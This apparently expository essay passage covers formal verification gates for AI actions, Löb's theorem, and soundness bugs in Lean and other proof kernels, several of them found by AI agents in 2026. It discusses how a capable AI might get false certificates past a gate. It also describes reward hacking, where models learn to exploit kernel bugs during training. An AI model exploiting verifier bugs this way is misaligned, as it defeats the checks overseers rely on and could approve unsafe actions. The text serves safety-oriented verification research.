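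The rule also blocks some safe actions, because it depends on what the fallback policy could do next, even if the controller would have carried on safely. Suppose a car's fallback policy is to brake to a halt, and the gate checks only one step ahead. The gate will never let the car drive onto a railway crossing, because braking there would leave the car on the tracks. Kim and colleagues compare several methods, including one called gatekeeper (distinct from ARIA's gatekeeper), which searches for the longest stretch of normal driving after which the fallback policy still works. It can approve the whole crossing if the car can stop safely on the far side. They prove that this method lets the controller act wherever the one-step method does.

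To look that far ahead, the gatekeeper simulates the controller. According to the Vingean principle, this is impractical when the controller is an AI smarter than the people and programs checking it. The AI would instead have to commit to the whole crossing in advance, as it did when it wrote out the choice of drain.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or else shut down or switch to a safe mode. This resembles the same rule with longer steps. For a one-day approval, the certificate would have to cover everything the AI might do that day and show that the safe mode will still be available at the end. In their self-driving example, the backup system has a more limited specification than the main system and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings. This is sensible because the backup may have to take over just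 when the main world model turns out to be wrong.

A safe fallback doesn't help with goals that have no deadline. In the earlier example of the agent that wants a button pressed, the fallback policy could still press the button after each step of waiting, so a gate that followed this rule would approve waiting forever. A deadline prevents this. If the specification requires a full tank by noon on Friday, and the fallback policy needs 20 hours to fill it, the gate stops approving delays at 4 p.m. on Thursday.

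### Accepting any proof, or testing a fixed criterion

People can use their belief in T to carry out the induction. Whether T itself can prove the gate safe depends on what the gate accepts.

Suppose the gate accepts any output that comes with a proof in T that the output is safe. To prove this gate safe, T would have to prove line 2 of the people's argument. By Löb's theorem, a sound theory can do this only if every output is safe.

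Now suppose the gate runs a fixed test c that always gives an answer, and that T has already proved

for every output x: if x passes c, then x is safe.

T can prove from the gate's code that every approved output passes c, and therefore that every approved output is safe. This proof doesn't depend on any claim about what T can prove, so it needs no reflection principle. For the slow valve, the test could be "open the valve only if the level is at most 90", and one short proof covers every use of the test.

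The AI can still do the difficult part when the test is fixed. The certificate for the tank with the fast valve was the claim "the level is at most L", with L = 95. T can prove once that the tank is safe whenever such a claim holds at the start, stays true after each step and has an L of at most 100. The AI then looks for a suitable L, and the gate checks it by arithmetic. The compact certificates that Ammann wants AI systems to find for neural networks are similar, since a valid certificate implies the property people care about.

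The gate can even test whether x comes with a valid proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that x is safe. ZFC proves that every theorem of PA is true, so it can prove this gate safe. It couldn't if the gate accepted any valid ZFC proof that x is safe.

A limit on the length of certificates also removes the obstacle in principle. A proof in T could go through every text up to the limit, repeating each valid proof and confirming that the rest are invalid. But with an alphabet of 100 symbols and a limit of 1,000 symbols per certificate, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of the maximum length alone, so the resulting proof would be far too long to fit in any certificate the gate could accept.

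A fixed test is less flexible than a gate that accepts any proof in T. Suppose the world model implies that the inflow is at most 2 while one pump is off for repair. Opening the valve at 96 is then safe, because the water can rise only to 98 and then to 100. A gate that accepts any proof in T can approve this as soon as the AI proves it. A gate with the rule "at most 90" blocks it until people add the new case and prove that the revised test is sufficient.

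*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) presents a gate with fixed tests for an AI agent that works with computer files. The agent proposes an action, and Lean checks conditions that must hold before and after it. For example, a rule might let the agent delete a file only if the file is in the agent's own folder. When Koomullil injected unsafe actions, the gate blocked 67% of them, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. It never blocked a legitimate destructive action.

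This was well short of Koomullil's 95% target. The conditions did not cover everything that made an action unsafe, and the log showed which ones needed extending. Löb's theorem had nothing to do with these failures. Making a gate's logic simple enough for T to prove things about it does not make the specification complete.

### Whose goals have to stay the same?

An AI behind a gate doesn't need stable goals. If it stops wanting to balance a power grid and starts wanting to make as many paperclips as possible, the gate still requires the same certificates. But the gate and everything it relies on must stay stable.

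A gate has no goals, so it lacks an agent's incentive to preserve them and won't resist being changed. Its stability depends on the people who maintain it. ARIA's original programme thesis called for teams to audit the world models, because every certificate would depend on those models. In the revised thesis, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proof checking scales up. She also asks whether the institutions that adopt these tools will keep the channels people now use to hold them to human interests.

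Institutions can drift too. Suppose a grid operator loses money whenever the gate rejects a proposal, and every year it persuades the regulator to raise the permitted risk by 10%. After twenty years the permitted risk is 6.7 times the original, though no single increase looks large.

Forbidding all changes to the specification would not be a good answer either. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to express society's limits on risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation, and a society may have good reasons to change its mind. The people who approve changes have to distinguish an improvement from a gradual loss of standards. A self-modifying agent faces much the same problem when it considers changing itself, except that people don't have to solve it by proving theorems in a fixed theory.

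### Can the top level stay fixed?

Some researchers would rather assume a fixed top level and study how far an AI can improve beneath it. The AI could gain better search methods, new neural networks and much more knowledge while the proof checker stays the same. This seems to leave a lot of room for improvement, since Lean's kernel applies the same rules to a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 as to the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem. It is also easier to prove things about a system if part of it never changes.

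An AI can also choose designs that are easy to check. For example, it can divide all the situations a controller might face into a finite number of groups and list every move that might be possible between them. A simple program can then confirm that no series of moves leads to a dangerous group. Engineers have used methods like this to verify complicated systems without running into the Löbian obstacle.

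Others reply that such methods won't be enough when AI systems design their own successors many times over. The millionth version might use principles that neither people nor the early versions understand, so nobody could check its design in detail beforehand. We would have to argue that it is safe because a safe version built it, that this builder was safe because another safe version built it, and so on. To accept this argument, an early version has to trust reasoning it hasn't seen, so it faces the Löbian obstacle.

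If every version acts only through the same gate, people can rely on their understanding of the gate instead. This is a good answer as long as the gate remains in place and can examine everything that matters. It stops working if a successor can act where the gate doesn't reach, for example on computers it has acquired for itself.

A fixed top level might also limit a very capable AI. PA cannot prove the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, so a gate that accepted only proofs in PA might reject a proposal whose safety depended on that theorem, even though ZFC proves it. A gate that used ZFC could accept proofs of many more theorems, and the safety of a power grid or a drug seems unlikely to depend on mathematics beyond ZFC.

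The case for keeping the proof checker fixed is therefore fairly strong, but the case for never changing the world model is weak. A gate with a world model from 1930 might well have approved chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants. They were neither flammable nor very toxic, unlike several of the chemicals they replaced, and nobody yet knew they would damage the ozone layer.

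## Why believe the verifier itself?

Anyone who relies on a gate has to believe that its theory is sound and that its verifier correctly checks proofs in that theory. Developers of proof assistants have had to justify both beliefs for decades. They mostly worry more about bugs in the program than about the theory, which usually resembles the set theory that mathematicians have used for a century. Bugs became a more pressing worry in 2026 because AI models began to find ways to get false proofs past the checkers.

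### Sending every proof through a small kernel

A proof assistant contains a lot of code for interpreting what users type, searching for proofs, and filling in steps too tedious to write by hand. Some of this code is bound to contain mistakes, so designers try to ensure that most mistakes cannot produce a false theorem.

HOL Light, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), treats theorems as a special kind of data that only its kernel can create. If the rest of the program gives the kernel the theorems "p and q are equivalent" and "p", the kernel returns the theorem "q". If the program gives it only "p", no rule leads to "q", so the kernel creates nothing. A faulty search procedure can therefore waste time or fail, but it cannot make a false theorem. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison (2006) compares this to an operating system, in which only the kernel runs with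 full privileges. HOL Light's kernel has ten rules of inference and about 400 lines of code.

Programmers call this the LCF approach, after an earlier prover at Edinburgh. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), which confirmed the densest way to pack equal spheres, relied on it. That paper rates a formal proof in HOL Light as orders of magnitude more reliable than one that has only been peer reviewed.

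A proof assistant can also write out each finished proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. This is called the de Bruijn criterion, and it lets people who distrust the original program write their own checker. Another prover, HOL Zero, rechecked the main statement of the Kepler proof. Lean can also export its proofs, and Chris Bailey has written an independent kernel in Rust, nanoda, to check them.

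*Type Checking in Lean 4* describes Lean's kernel as the minimum machinery that its logical language requires. That minimum is larger than HOL Light's because Lean's theory has more built into it. For example, a Lean user can define the natural numbers by stating that 0 is one of them and that each has a successor, and the kernel then generates the matching principle of induction. In HOL Light, code outside the kernel must derive that principle using its kernel's ten rules. If Lean's kernel generated a wrong principle from an odd definition, it would in effect add a false axiom.

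The kernel also depends on everything beneath it. HOL Light runs in the language OCaml, which at the time let programs change a piece of text after creating it. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) explains that someone could use this to edit a theorem so that it stated something different from what the kernel had proved. The user could then see a false theorem even if all 400 lines of the kernel were correct.

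Lean has had such problems too. In April 2026, *Who watches the watchers* described a weekend in which a Claude agent attacked the compression library that an AI had rewritten in Lean and proved correct. In more than 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program needs in order to run. The error affected every version of Lean released up to then. The agent also found a way to crash the library's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

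The nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from September 2026 came from another error outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a string. Trail of Bits found the error while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code-review method. Lean allows a proof to rely on the result of running compiled code, which is faster than checking every step in the kernel. Anyone who accepts such a proof must also trust the compiler and functions like this one. A gate could refuse proofs that use this shortcut, since Lean records its use as an extra axiom.

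### Proving a kernel correct

Since a kernel is a program, people can try to prove it correct. Harrison was mainly concerned with how a kernel handles variables. From "for every x, some y is different from x", we can infer that some y is different from any particular number. But replacing x with y gives "some y is different from y", which is false. A kernel has to rename the inner y before replacing x, and almost all the implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives had involved renaming.

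Harrison wrote a model of the kernel inside HOL Light, following the real code closely, and defined the meaning of every HOL statement in terms of sets. He then proved that each rule leads only from true statements to true statements. It follows that HOL is consistent, provided that the sets used in the definition exist. By Gödel's second theorem, HOL cannot prove its own consistency outright, so Harrison proved two neighbouring results:

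- HOL with one extra axiom proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

The extra axiom asserts that some set is large enough to hold a model of HOL. HOL starts with an infinite collection and can form the collection of all its subsets, then all the subsets of that, and so on without end. A model needs room for every one of these collections, and HOL cannot prove that any single set is large enough. Ordinary set theory can, so anyone who accepts it doesn't need to assume anything more.

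Without the axiom of infinity, all the collections can be finite. The two truth values give 2² = 4 functions from truth values to truth values, 2⁴ = 16 functions from those functions to truth values, and so on. The collections grow quickly, but a single infinite set can contain them all, and full HOL can prove that such a set exists. This weaker result is still useful because a renaming bug would produce a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity.

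HOL Light checked the proof of its own correctness, so a bug in HOL Light could have let a false proof through. Harrison replies that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would be unlikely to turn up in this particular proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to be checked in Isabelle, another proof assistant with a similar logic but a very different program. Harrison's argument about likelihood is convincing when a person has written the proof and wants it to be right, but it would be much weaker if the proof came from an AI that was looking for such a bug.

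Harrison left out the rules for making definitions and modelled some features of OCaml only roughly. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues filled much of this gap by covering definitions and producing a working kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a precise mathematical meaning and a verified compiler. They proved that the kernel's functions, when run on valid theorems, finish and return only valid theorems. The larger project aimed to build a complete prover in machine code that would never print a false theorem, and it led to Candle, a verified counterpart of HOL Light.

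HOL can prove that its rules preserve truth in every model of HOL, because this claim would hold trivially if no model existed. Gödel's theorem applies to proving consistency, which also requires a model. Kumar and colleagues wrote the assumption they needed for this into their theorem, which begins "if there is a set theory with an infinite set", instead of adding an axiom to HOL.

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, does similar work for the proof assistant Rocq, formerly Coq. Checking a proof in Rocq may involve running programs that appear inside the proof, so checking is guaranteed to finish only if these programs always finish. This property, called normalization, implies that the theory is consistent, because one could fully simplify any proof of a falsehood, and no fully simplified proof establishes a falsehood. Rocq therefore cannot prove normalization for its own theory. According to *Martin-Löf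 à la Coq* (2023), MetaRocq verifies a checker for a theory very close to Rocq's, assuming normalization.

One could instead prove normalization in a stronger theory. Rocq sorts its types into levels, called universes, to avoid the paradoxes that a type of all types would cause. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) observes that one can hope to prove a theory with n universes consistent only in a theory with at least n + 1, which leads back to the descending tower of theories. *Towards a Scalable Proof Engine* (2023) reports that experts commonly believe up to four extra universes are enough to prove normalization. Löb's theorem also comes up in practice there, because a faster proof tool for Rocq has to interpret Rocq's own expressions, and a tool that could interpret all of them would yield a proof of a falsehood. The paper proposes supplying extra universes as needed.

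Lean4Lean is a version of Lean's kernel written in Lean. Mario Carneiro and others are trying to prove that whatever it accepts follows from the rules of Lean's theory. The proof is unfinished. The last missing parts include inductive types, which are definitions that produce a principle of induction.

| Project | What people have proved | What has to come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison's model of HOL Light | The rules without definitions are sound, and the modelled kernel follows them | A set large enough to model HOL, unless one drops the axiom of infinity |
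| The CakeML kernel behind Candle | The rules with definitions are sound, and the working kernel follows them | A set theory with an infinite set |
| MetaRocq | A checker for a theory close to Rocq's follows its rules | Normalization |
| Lean4Lean | Parts of a proof that the checker follows Lean's rules | Nothing for that claim, but a stronger theory to show that Lean's rules are consistent |

None of these communities asks a system to prove itself sound, and such a proof would be poor evidence. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is sound, so a user could not tell from the proof's existence alone whether the theory was sound.

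People must trust the assumptions behind a proof about the verifier before it can persuade them. Harrison's proof, for example, can make mathematicians more confident in the renaming code only if they already believe in ordinary set theory.

### Searching for bugs with AI

Proofs about kernels take years, and most people use kernels that nobody has verified. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains why ordinary testing doesn't make up for this. Soundness bugs are rare, and they tend to occur where the developer never thought anything could go wrong and so wrote no test.

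An AI can look at the same code without sharing the developer's assumptions. In March 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of a falsehood in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in the lean4lean checker, but none in Lean's official kernel.

The bug counts also depend on how long the model searched and how well it understood each program, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. Finding no bugs in Lean's official kernel showed only that any bugs there were hard for that model to find, and stronger models became available within months.

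Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 announced a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of anything, but only by running a malicious program in the same process. Such a program could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways.

For this reason, Lean's developers recommend *Comparator* for proofs from untrusted sources. A Lean file can change how Lean reads the rest of the file, so text that looks like a theorem may mean something else. Comparator runs the submitted code in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as plain data, which cannot run anything. It then checks that the proof proves the intended statement and passes it to the kernel, and optionally to nanoda. The bug of 22 July did not affect people who used Comparator.

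### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found a counterexample in almost a century of trying.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar, who worked on model polymorphism, the CakeML kernel and Candle, published an AI-assisted disproof in Lean. It had no missing steps, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. But the disproof was false, and it relied on a kernel bug (issue 14576).

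skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post that quotes the developers' own account at length, gives the timing. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a falsehood and reported it. The developers posted a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

The bug was in how the kernel handled inductive types. Some definitions place a new type inside an existing one, as when a family tree consists of a person and a list of smaller family trees. The kernel builds a simplified helper definition for these and checks that instead. Some parts of the original were missing from the helper, so the kernel never checked them. The part of Lean that reads source files does check them, so an ordinary user would have seen an error message. The developers describe the bug as a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

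Nanoda did check the parts that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. In another kind of expression, it did not check that the type name was correct. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda had received a fix a week before anyone reported the official kernel's bug. The disproof used an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, and put it where the official kernel did not check. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs came to light because models had become strong enough to find them.

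Comparator did not protect its users this time, because the false proof still passed the check after being exported as plain data. Lean4lean had the bug too, because its code for inductive types was translated from the official kernel's. Lean's notice of 28 July 2026 advised anyone who had to guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean, and promised investment in testing and in more independent kernels.

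Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list twelve changes to the kernel. Five of them fixed definite soundness bugs, including 14576, and two of those bugs could get past Comparator when it used only the official kernel. Most of the other changes added checks as a precaution. Another release on 21 August fixed more soundness bugs, some of which OpenAI's internal models had found.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written in response to the Collatz episode, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as well as in Lean. Lean may simply be attracting more attention, now that AI companies use it for their most famous proofs.

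### How much do independent kernels help?

In March 2026 Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, argued for having several independent kernels, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them. The argument is strong against accidental errors. If two kernels each wrongly accept one flawed proof in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated, only about one flawed proof in a million will pass both.

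A second kernel gives less protection against an AI that searches for bugs. Suppose the AI needs a month to find a bug in each kernel. Within two months it can find both and exploit them in a single proof, as the Collatz disproof did. The second kernel has then only doubled the AI's work, whereas the calculation about honest mistakes suggested it would make a false proof a thousand times less likely to pass.

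Bugs are not always this easy to combine. The official kernel ignored part of a definition, so that part could contain anything nanoda would accept. If the official kernel had checked that part but done so incorrectly, the same expression would have had to trigger bugs in both programs. De Moura's argument also still holds in a weaker form, because the disproof needed two distinct bugs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

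One of the bugs described in Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 is more troubling. The kernel sometimes has to determine whether an expression is a statement or data. In certain cases where it could not determine this, it treated the expression as data instead of rejecting it, which let a false proof avoid a safeguard. Nanoda accepted the same false proof, so a second kernel added no protection here. The developers believe that lean4lean does not have this bug.

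The same release fixed an error in how the kernel cached its earlier comparisons. Whether it treated two expressions as equal could depend on which others it had compared first. An OpenAI agent used this error to construct two different proofs of a falsehood, and nanoda rejected both. The runtime also had a fault that could make a counter overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory and corrupt the kernel's data.

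| Bug | Lean's official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a definition (July) | Accepted the false proof | Accepted it in a week-old version, through a separate bug | Had the same bug |
| Statement mistaken for data (August) | Accepted the false proof | Accepted it too | Probably unaffected |
| Comparisons that depended on their order (August) | Accepted the false proofs | Rejected them | Not reported |
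| Overflowing counter (August) | Could accept a false proof | Unaffected | Not reported, but it runs on the same runtime |

Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation" because it derives directly from the official kernel, which is why it shared the July bug. Yet lean4lean seems to have avoided the August bug that affected nanoda, which a different programmer wrote in a different language. Separate authorship makes shared mistakes less likely but does not rule them out.

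It would help if the programmers all worked from the same complete description of Lean's theory. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Lean has no such description, and its theory is in practice whatever the kernel accepts. Someone writing a new kernel then has to learn the difficult cases from the old one, and may copy its mistakes. HOL is in a better position because its ten rules fit on a page and have a published meaning in terms of sets.

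A gate that required current versions of all three checkers to agree would probably have rejected the false proofs from both July and August, but those cases cover only known bugs. Requiring agreement also makes the gate more likely to reject a valid proof because one checker is faulty. Lean Kernel Arena, which tests checkers on both valid and invalid proofs, ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept and only then by how few valid ones they reject. A gate with a safe fallback policy should likewise put rejecting invalid proofs ahead of accepting valid ones.

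### Proofs from an AI that gains by cheating

The LessWrong post describes a $256 bet between its authors, Max and Thomas. Max bets that by September 2027 someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result that passes Comparator but has a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to find, even with two or more experienced Lean programmers examining the proof. Either a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement of the theorem would count.

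Max's reason is how AI companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward when it succeeds at a task, and "Lean accepts the proof" is a convenient test of success. But this test also rewards a false proof if Lean accepts it, so a model that stumbles on a kernel bug during training would learn to use it. Max thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by looking for them, or found some because a model cheated in training.

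Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, expects more soundness bugs and more cheating but thinks that people will notice. An exported proof is inert data, which investigators can examine in many ways without running the attacker's code. For example, the bad definition in the Collatz disproof produces an error as soon as someone turns it back into ordinary source code. Thomas is more worried about a small trick hidden in a very large proof. Someone reading one line a second for 48 hours without a break would cover 172,800 lines, about 1.3% of the 13 million in the Fermat proof, so investigators would have to rely on automated searches for anything unusual.

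A gate has a harder task than the mathematicians who looked at Kumar's disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The false disproof did no damage in the three days between its publication and the bug report, and most mathematicians would have been suspicious of a sudden answer to such a famous problem. But nothing looks odd about a certificate that opening a valve is safe, and if it is false, the tank may overflow long before anyone examines the proof.

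The builders of a gate can reduce this risk by accepting fewer kinds of proof. Most of the serious Lean bugs involved elaborate definitions that a certificate for a water tank does not need. The claim "the level is at most 95" requires only a little arithmetic, and a checker for such claims could be far simpler than Lean's kernel. For proofs that do need inductive types, Breitner has begun work on a tool that translates them into simpler definitions. A verified kernel for a smaller theory could then recheck the translated proof.

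Some bugs will remain, and fixing one means replacing part of the verifier. Lean's users had good reason to install the corrected kernel of 28 July as soon as they could, although nobody had proved it sound. The August releases soon showed that it was still unsound.

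## What happens when the verifier is upgraded?

Besides fixing bugs, engineers may want to replace a verifier with a faster program that checks proofs in the same theory, or with one that uses a stronger theory and so accepts proofs of more statements. In either case, they could use the old verifier to check a proof that the new one is safe to use. How useful this check is depends on what the proof establishes and whether the old verifier was sound.

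### Two claims about a new verifier

Let V be the old verifier, T its theory and V′ the proposed replacement. Write V(p, φ) for "V accepts p as a proof of φ". Someone could try to prove either of two claims in T:

- **V′ is faithful to V.** For all x and φ, if V′(x, φ), then there is some p such that V(p, φ).
- **V′ accepts only truths.** For each φ and all x, if V′(x, φ), then φ.

A faithful verifier accepts a statement only if the old verifier would accept some proof of it. The other claim, which doesn't involve the old verifier, is that whatever V′ accepts is true.

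T can often prove faithfulness, because faithfulness only concerns what two programs do with text. If V′ is an exact copy of V, the proof takes one line, since p can be x itself. The agent that Fallenstein and Soares analyzed could not approve even an exact copy of itself, because it had to prove that the copy's conclusions would be true.

To get from faithfulness to truth, T would have to prove "if V accepts some proof of φ, then φ", which is □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only when it already proves φ. T therefore cannot prove that V′ accepts only truths if V′ accepts every proof in T or in a stronger theory. T may be able to prove this if V′ uses a weaker theory, such as Peano arithmetic (PA) when T is ZFC, but the gate would then reject many proofs it used to accept.

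Faithfulness is enough for the people who rely on the gate. They already believe that whatever T proves is true. If V′ is faithful, T proves everything that V′ accepts, so they don't have to believe anything new.

### How Milawa replaces its own proof checker

*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes Milawa, a program that uses faithfulness as its rule for upgrades. Milawa starts with a simple proof checker, Level 1, that accepts only the most basic steps of its logic. A user can write a new checker and ask Milawa to switch to it. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) gives the condition for a switch. The checker in use must first accept a proof that whenever the new checker accepts something as a proof of a formula, Level 1 would accept some fully detailed proof of the same formula.

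Two of Level 1's rules are enough to show how such a proof works:

- For any formula A, "not A, or A" holds.
- From "A or B" and "not A, or C", one can infer "B or C".

Suppose a new checker can also go directly from "A or B" to "B or A". Wherever it does, we can insert the line "not A, or A" and apply the second rule with C = A, which gives "B or A". Level 1 can therefore reach every formula that the shortcut reaches. Level 2 adds 26 shortcuts of this kind. One of them, which moves the brackets in "(A or B) or C", saves seven steps every time a proof uses it.

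Milawa has eleven levels. Level 11 accepts whole methods of proof search as single steps, so it is really a theorem prover. Davis used it to find the proofs that all the levels are faithful, before there was any reason to trust it. Another program then expanded each proof until the level below could check it. Like an AI behind a gate, level 11 could propose proofs but was not trusted to check them.

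The levels in between are there because detailed proofs are so long. Davis had Milawa build one moderately difficult proof, about its routine for calculating the values of expressions, at every level:

| Checker | Size of the proof, in millions of memory cells | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Too large for a computer with 32 GB of memory | – |
| Level 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| Level 4 | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
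| Level 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| Level 9 | 129 | 7 minutes |
| Level 11 | 27 | Under 3 minutes |

Only the proof that Level 2 is faithful had to consist entirely of basic steps, and it takes up 1.7 GB. In a shorter paper also titled *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Myreen and Davis explain that Milawa was meant to combine a small trusted kernel with large steps of reasoning. Other provers with small kernels have to break every proof down into basic steps as they run. In *Milawa*, a talk abstract, Moore points out that Milawa never has to produce the detailed proof, because Davis proved that it exists.

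Milawa can switch checkers any number of times because they all use the same theory, whereas an agent that uses the descending tower of theories loses a level with every rewrite. Suppose the current checker is faithful to Level 1 and accepts a proof that the next one is too. Then Level 1 would also accept some proof of that claim. If Milawa's logic is sound, the next checker is therefore faithful, and the same argument applies to the one after it. However often Milawa switches, it can only prove statements that Level 1 could have proved with enough time and memory.

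### What Milawa's users must still trust

Davis writes that trusting Level 11 requires us to trust only Level 1. That is true of the eleven checkers, but a user also relies on the system around them:

- **The logic.** Davis gives an ordinary mathematical proof that the axioms are true and that the rules lead only from truths to truths.
- **The Level 1 checker.** Its 800 lines of code have to follow the rules of the logic.
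- **The match between definitions and programs.** The proof of faithfulness is about a mathematical definition of the new checker, but the kernel runs a program in the language Lisp. If the two behaved differently, the proof would be about a checker that never runs.
- **The rule that permits a switch.** The kernel must demand the right claim about the right Level 1. For example, it makes users define Level 1 inside the logic exactly as it appears in the kernel's own code. Otherwise someone could define a lax checker under the same name and prove the new checker faithful to that.
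- **Everything underneath.** This includes the Lisp system, the operating system and the hardware.

To guard against faults in the last group, Davis rechecked all the proofs on several computers with different Lisp systems. Some runs crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof.

Davis and Myreen later verified most of the list using the proof assistant HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows that logic no matter how many times users switch checkers, and that a Lisp system built for the purpose runs the kernel correctly on a model of the processor. Users must still trust HOL4, the processor model, the operating system, a small unverified program that starts the system, and the definitions used to state the theorem.

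The verification found two minor bugs, neither of which affected soundness. Both appear in the printed text of Davis's thesis. Many careful people had read the kernel without noticing either bug, even though it is only about 1,700 lines long and Davis had written it to be obviously correct.

### Can a theory prove the switching rule safe?

HOL4's theory is stronger than Milawa's, and a proof that the switching rule is safe requires a stronger theory. To see why, imagine a checker that accepts any text as a proof of any statement. It is faithful only if T proves every statement, which means that T is inconsistent. The switching rule would install this checker if T proved it faithful. So to prove that the rule only ever installs faithful checkers, T would have to prove:

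if T proves that T is inconsistent, then T is inconsistent.

This has the form □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T can prove it only if T proves its own inconsistency, which no sound theory does. The Löbian obstacle therefore stops a gate from approving the rule it uses to approve new checkers, but not from approving the checkers themselves.

It is not enough for T to be consistent. For example, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent by Gödel's second theorem, although the new axiom is false. This theory proves that PA proves everything, and therefore that the theory itself proves everything. A gate that used this theory could install the checker that accepts any text.

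A stricter rule avoids the problem. Instead of a proof that some p exists, the gate could demand a translator, which is a program g that turns each new proof x into an old proof g(x) within a fixed number of steps. The claim to prove is then

for all x and φ, if V′(x, φ), then V(g(x), φ).

If the claim were false, it would fail for some particular x and φ. Running the programs would show the failure, so T could prove it and refute the claim. A consistent T therefore proves the claim only if it is true.

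T can even prove that this stricter rule installs only faithful checkers. Suppose the gate has installed V′ under this rule, and V′ accepts x as a proof of φ. Then φ has an old proof. If g(x) isn't one, T proves both that the translator always works and that it failed on x, so T is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ. Davis's own proofs work largely by constructing translators, though Milawa's switching rule doesn't require one.

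### Moving to a stronger theory

A gate that uses PA might later need ZFC. ZFC proves some statements that PA does not, such as the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, so the new verifier is not faithful to the old one. PA also cannot prove that the new verifier accepts only truths, since such a proof would also establish PA's consistency.

People therefore have to approve the upgrade, and they can switch the verifier to any theory they believe is sound. But each axiom they add might be false, and the old verifier cannot detect the error if it is.

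In some restricted cases, a gate can change its theory without this outside judgment. It could move along Fallenstein's infinite sequence of theories indefinitely if all its specifications were statements like "the tank never overflows". But its theory would never become stronger, because a consistent theory cannot prove the consistency of any theory that contains it.

Sometimes a stronger theory is faithful for all the statements that a gate needs. ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice, which says that for any collection of non-empty sets, one can pick an element from each, even without a rule for picking. Gödel's work implies that ZF proves every statement purely about whole numbers that ZFC proves, and ZF can prove this fact. Claims about what a program does can be coded as statements about whole numbers. A gate that used ZF only for such claims could therefore adopt the axiom of choice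 based on a proof that ZFC is faithful for them. Some of its proofs might become shorter, but it could not reach any new conclusions about programs.

### Repairing a bug

Suppose V has a bug that lets someone prove 0 = 1. V will then accept a proof of faithfulness for any replacement, whether a careful repair or a checker that accepts everything. Davis makes a similar point about provers in general, comparing having a prover verify itself to asking someone "Do you ever lie?"

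As with HOL Light's check of its own correctness proof, V's approval still provides some assurance if a careful engineer wrote the proof, but much less if an AI did.

People may learn little about a repair even from a valid proof of faithfulness. Many repairs just add a missing check, so V′ accepts only some of the proofs that V accepted. V′ is then faithful to V simply because it is stricter. This means the repair has not let in any new false proofs, which an engineer can often confirm by reading a few lines of code. But V′ may still accept false proofs that V accepted because of other bugs. To show that V′ follows the rules of T, people need evidence that does not depend on V, such as a proof checked by a different program.

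The history of ACL2, the industrial prover on which Davis modelled Milawa, suggests that other bugs are likely. Davis lists about forty reasoning errors that its developers fixed in seventeen releases between 1998 and 2009. They fixed the part that handles linear arithmetic in 2001, 2004 and 2006. In August 2009 they fixed an error involving a feature called ruler extenders, and they fixed that feature again a month later.

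After a repair, people can run V′ on all the certificates that V accepted. If a certificate passes, its approval no longer depends on the bug. If it fails, the claim may still be true, because a proof can include a faulty step by accident. Even so, the gate should suspend the approval until someone finds a new proof.

Rechecking helps most with approvals that are still in force. If the gate approved a water controller last year and the controller is still running, people can shut it down after a failed recheck, before the tank overflows. If the certificate was for opening a valve for one minute last Tuesday, rechecking can only show whether the proof was valid.

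Certificates for earlier upgrades of the verifier should come first, because much else depends on them. If the proof that Milawa's Level 3 is faithful turned out to be invalid, everything Level 3 had accepted would be in doubt, including the proof that Level 4 is faithful. Everything the higher levels had accepted would then be in doubt too.

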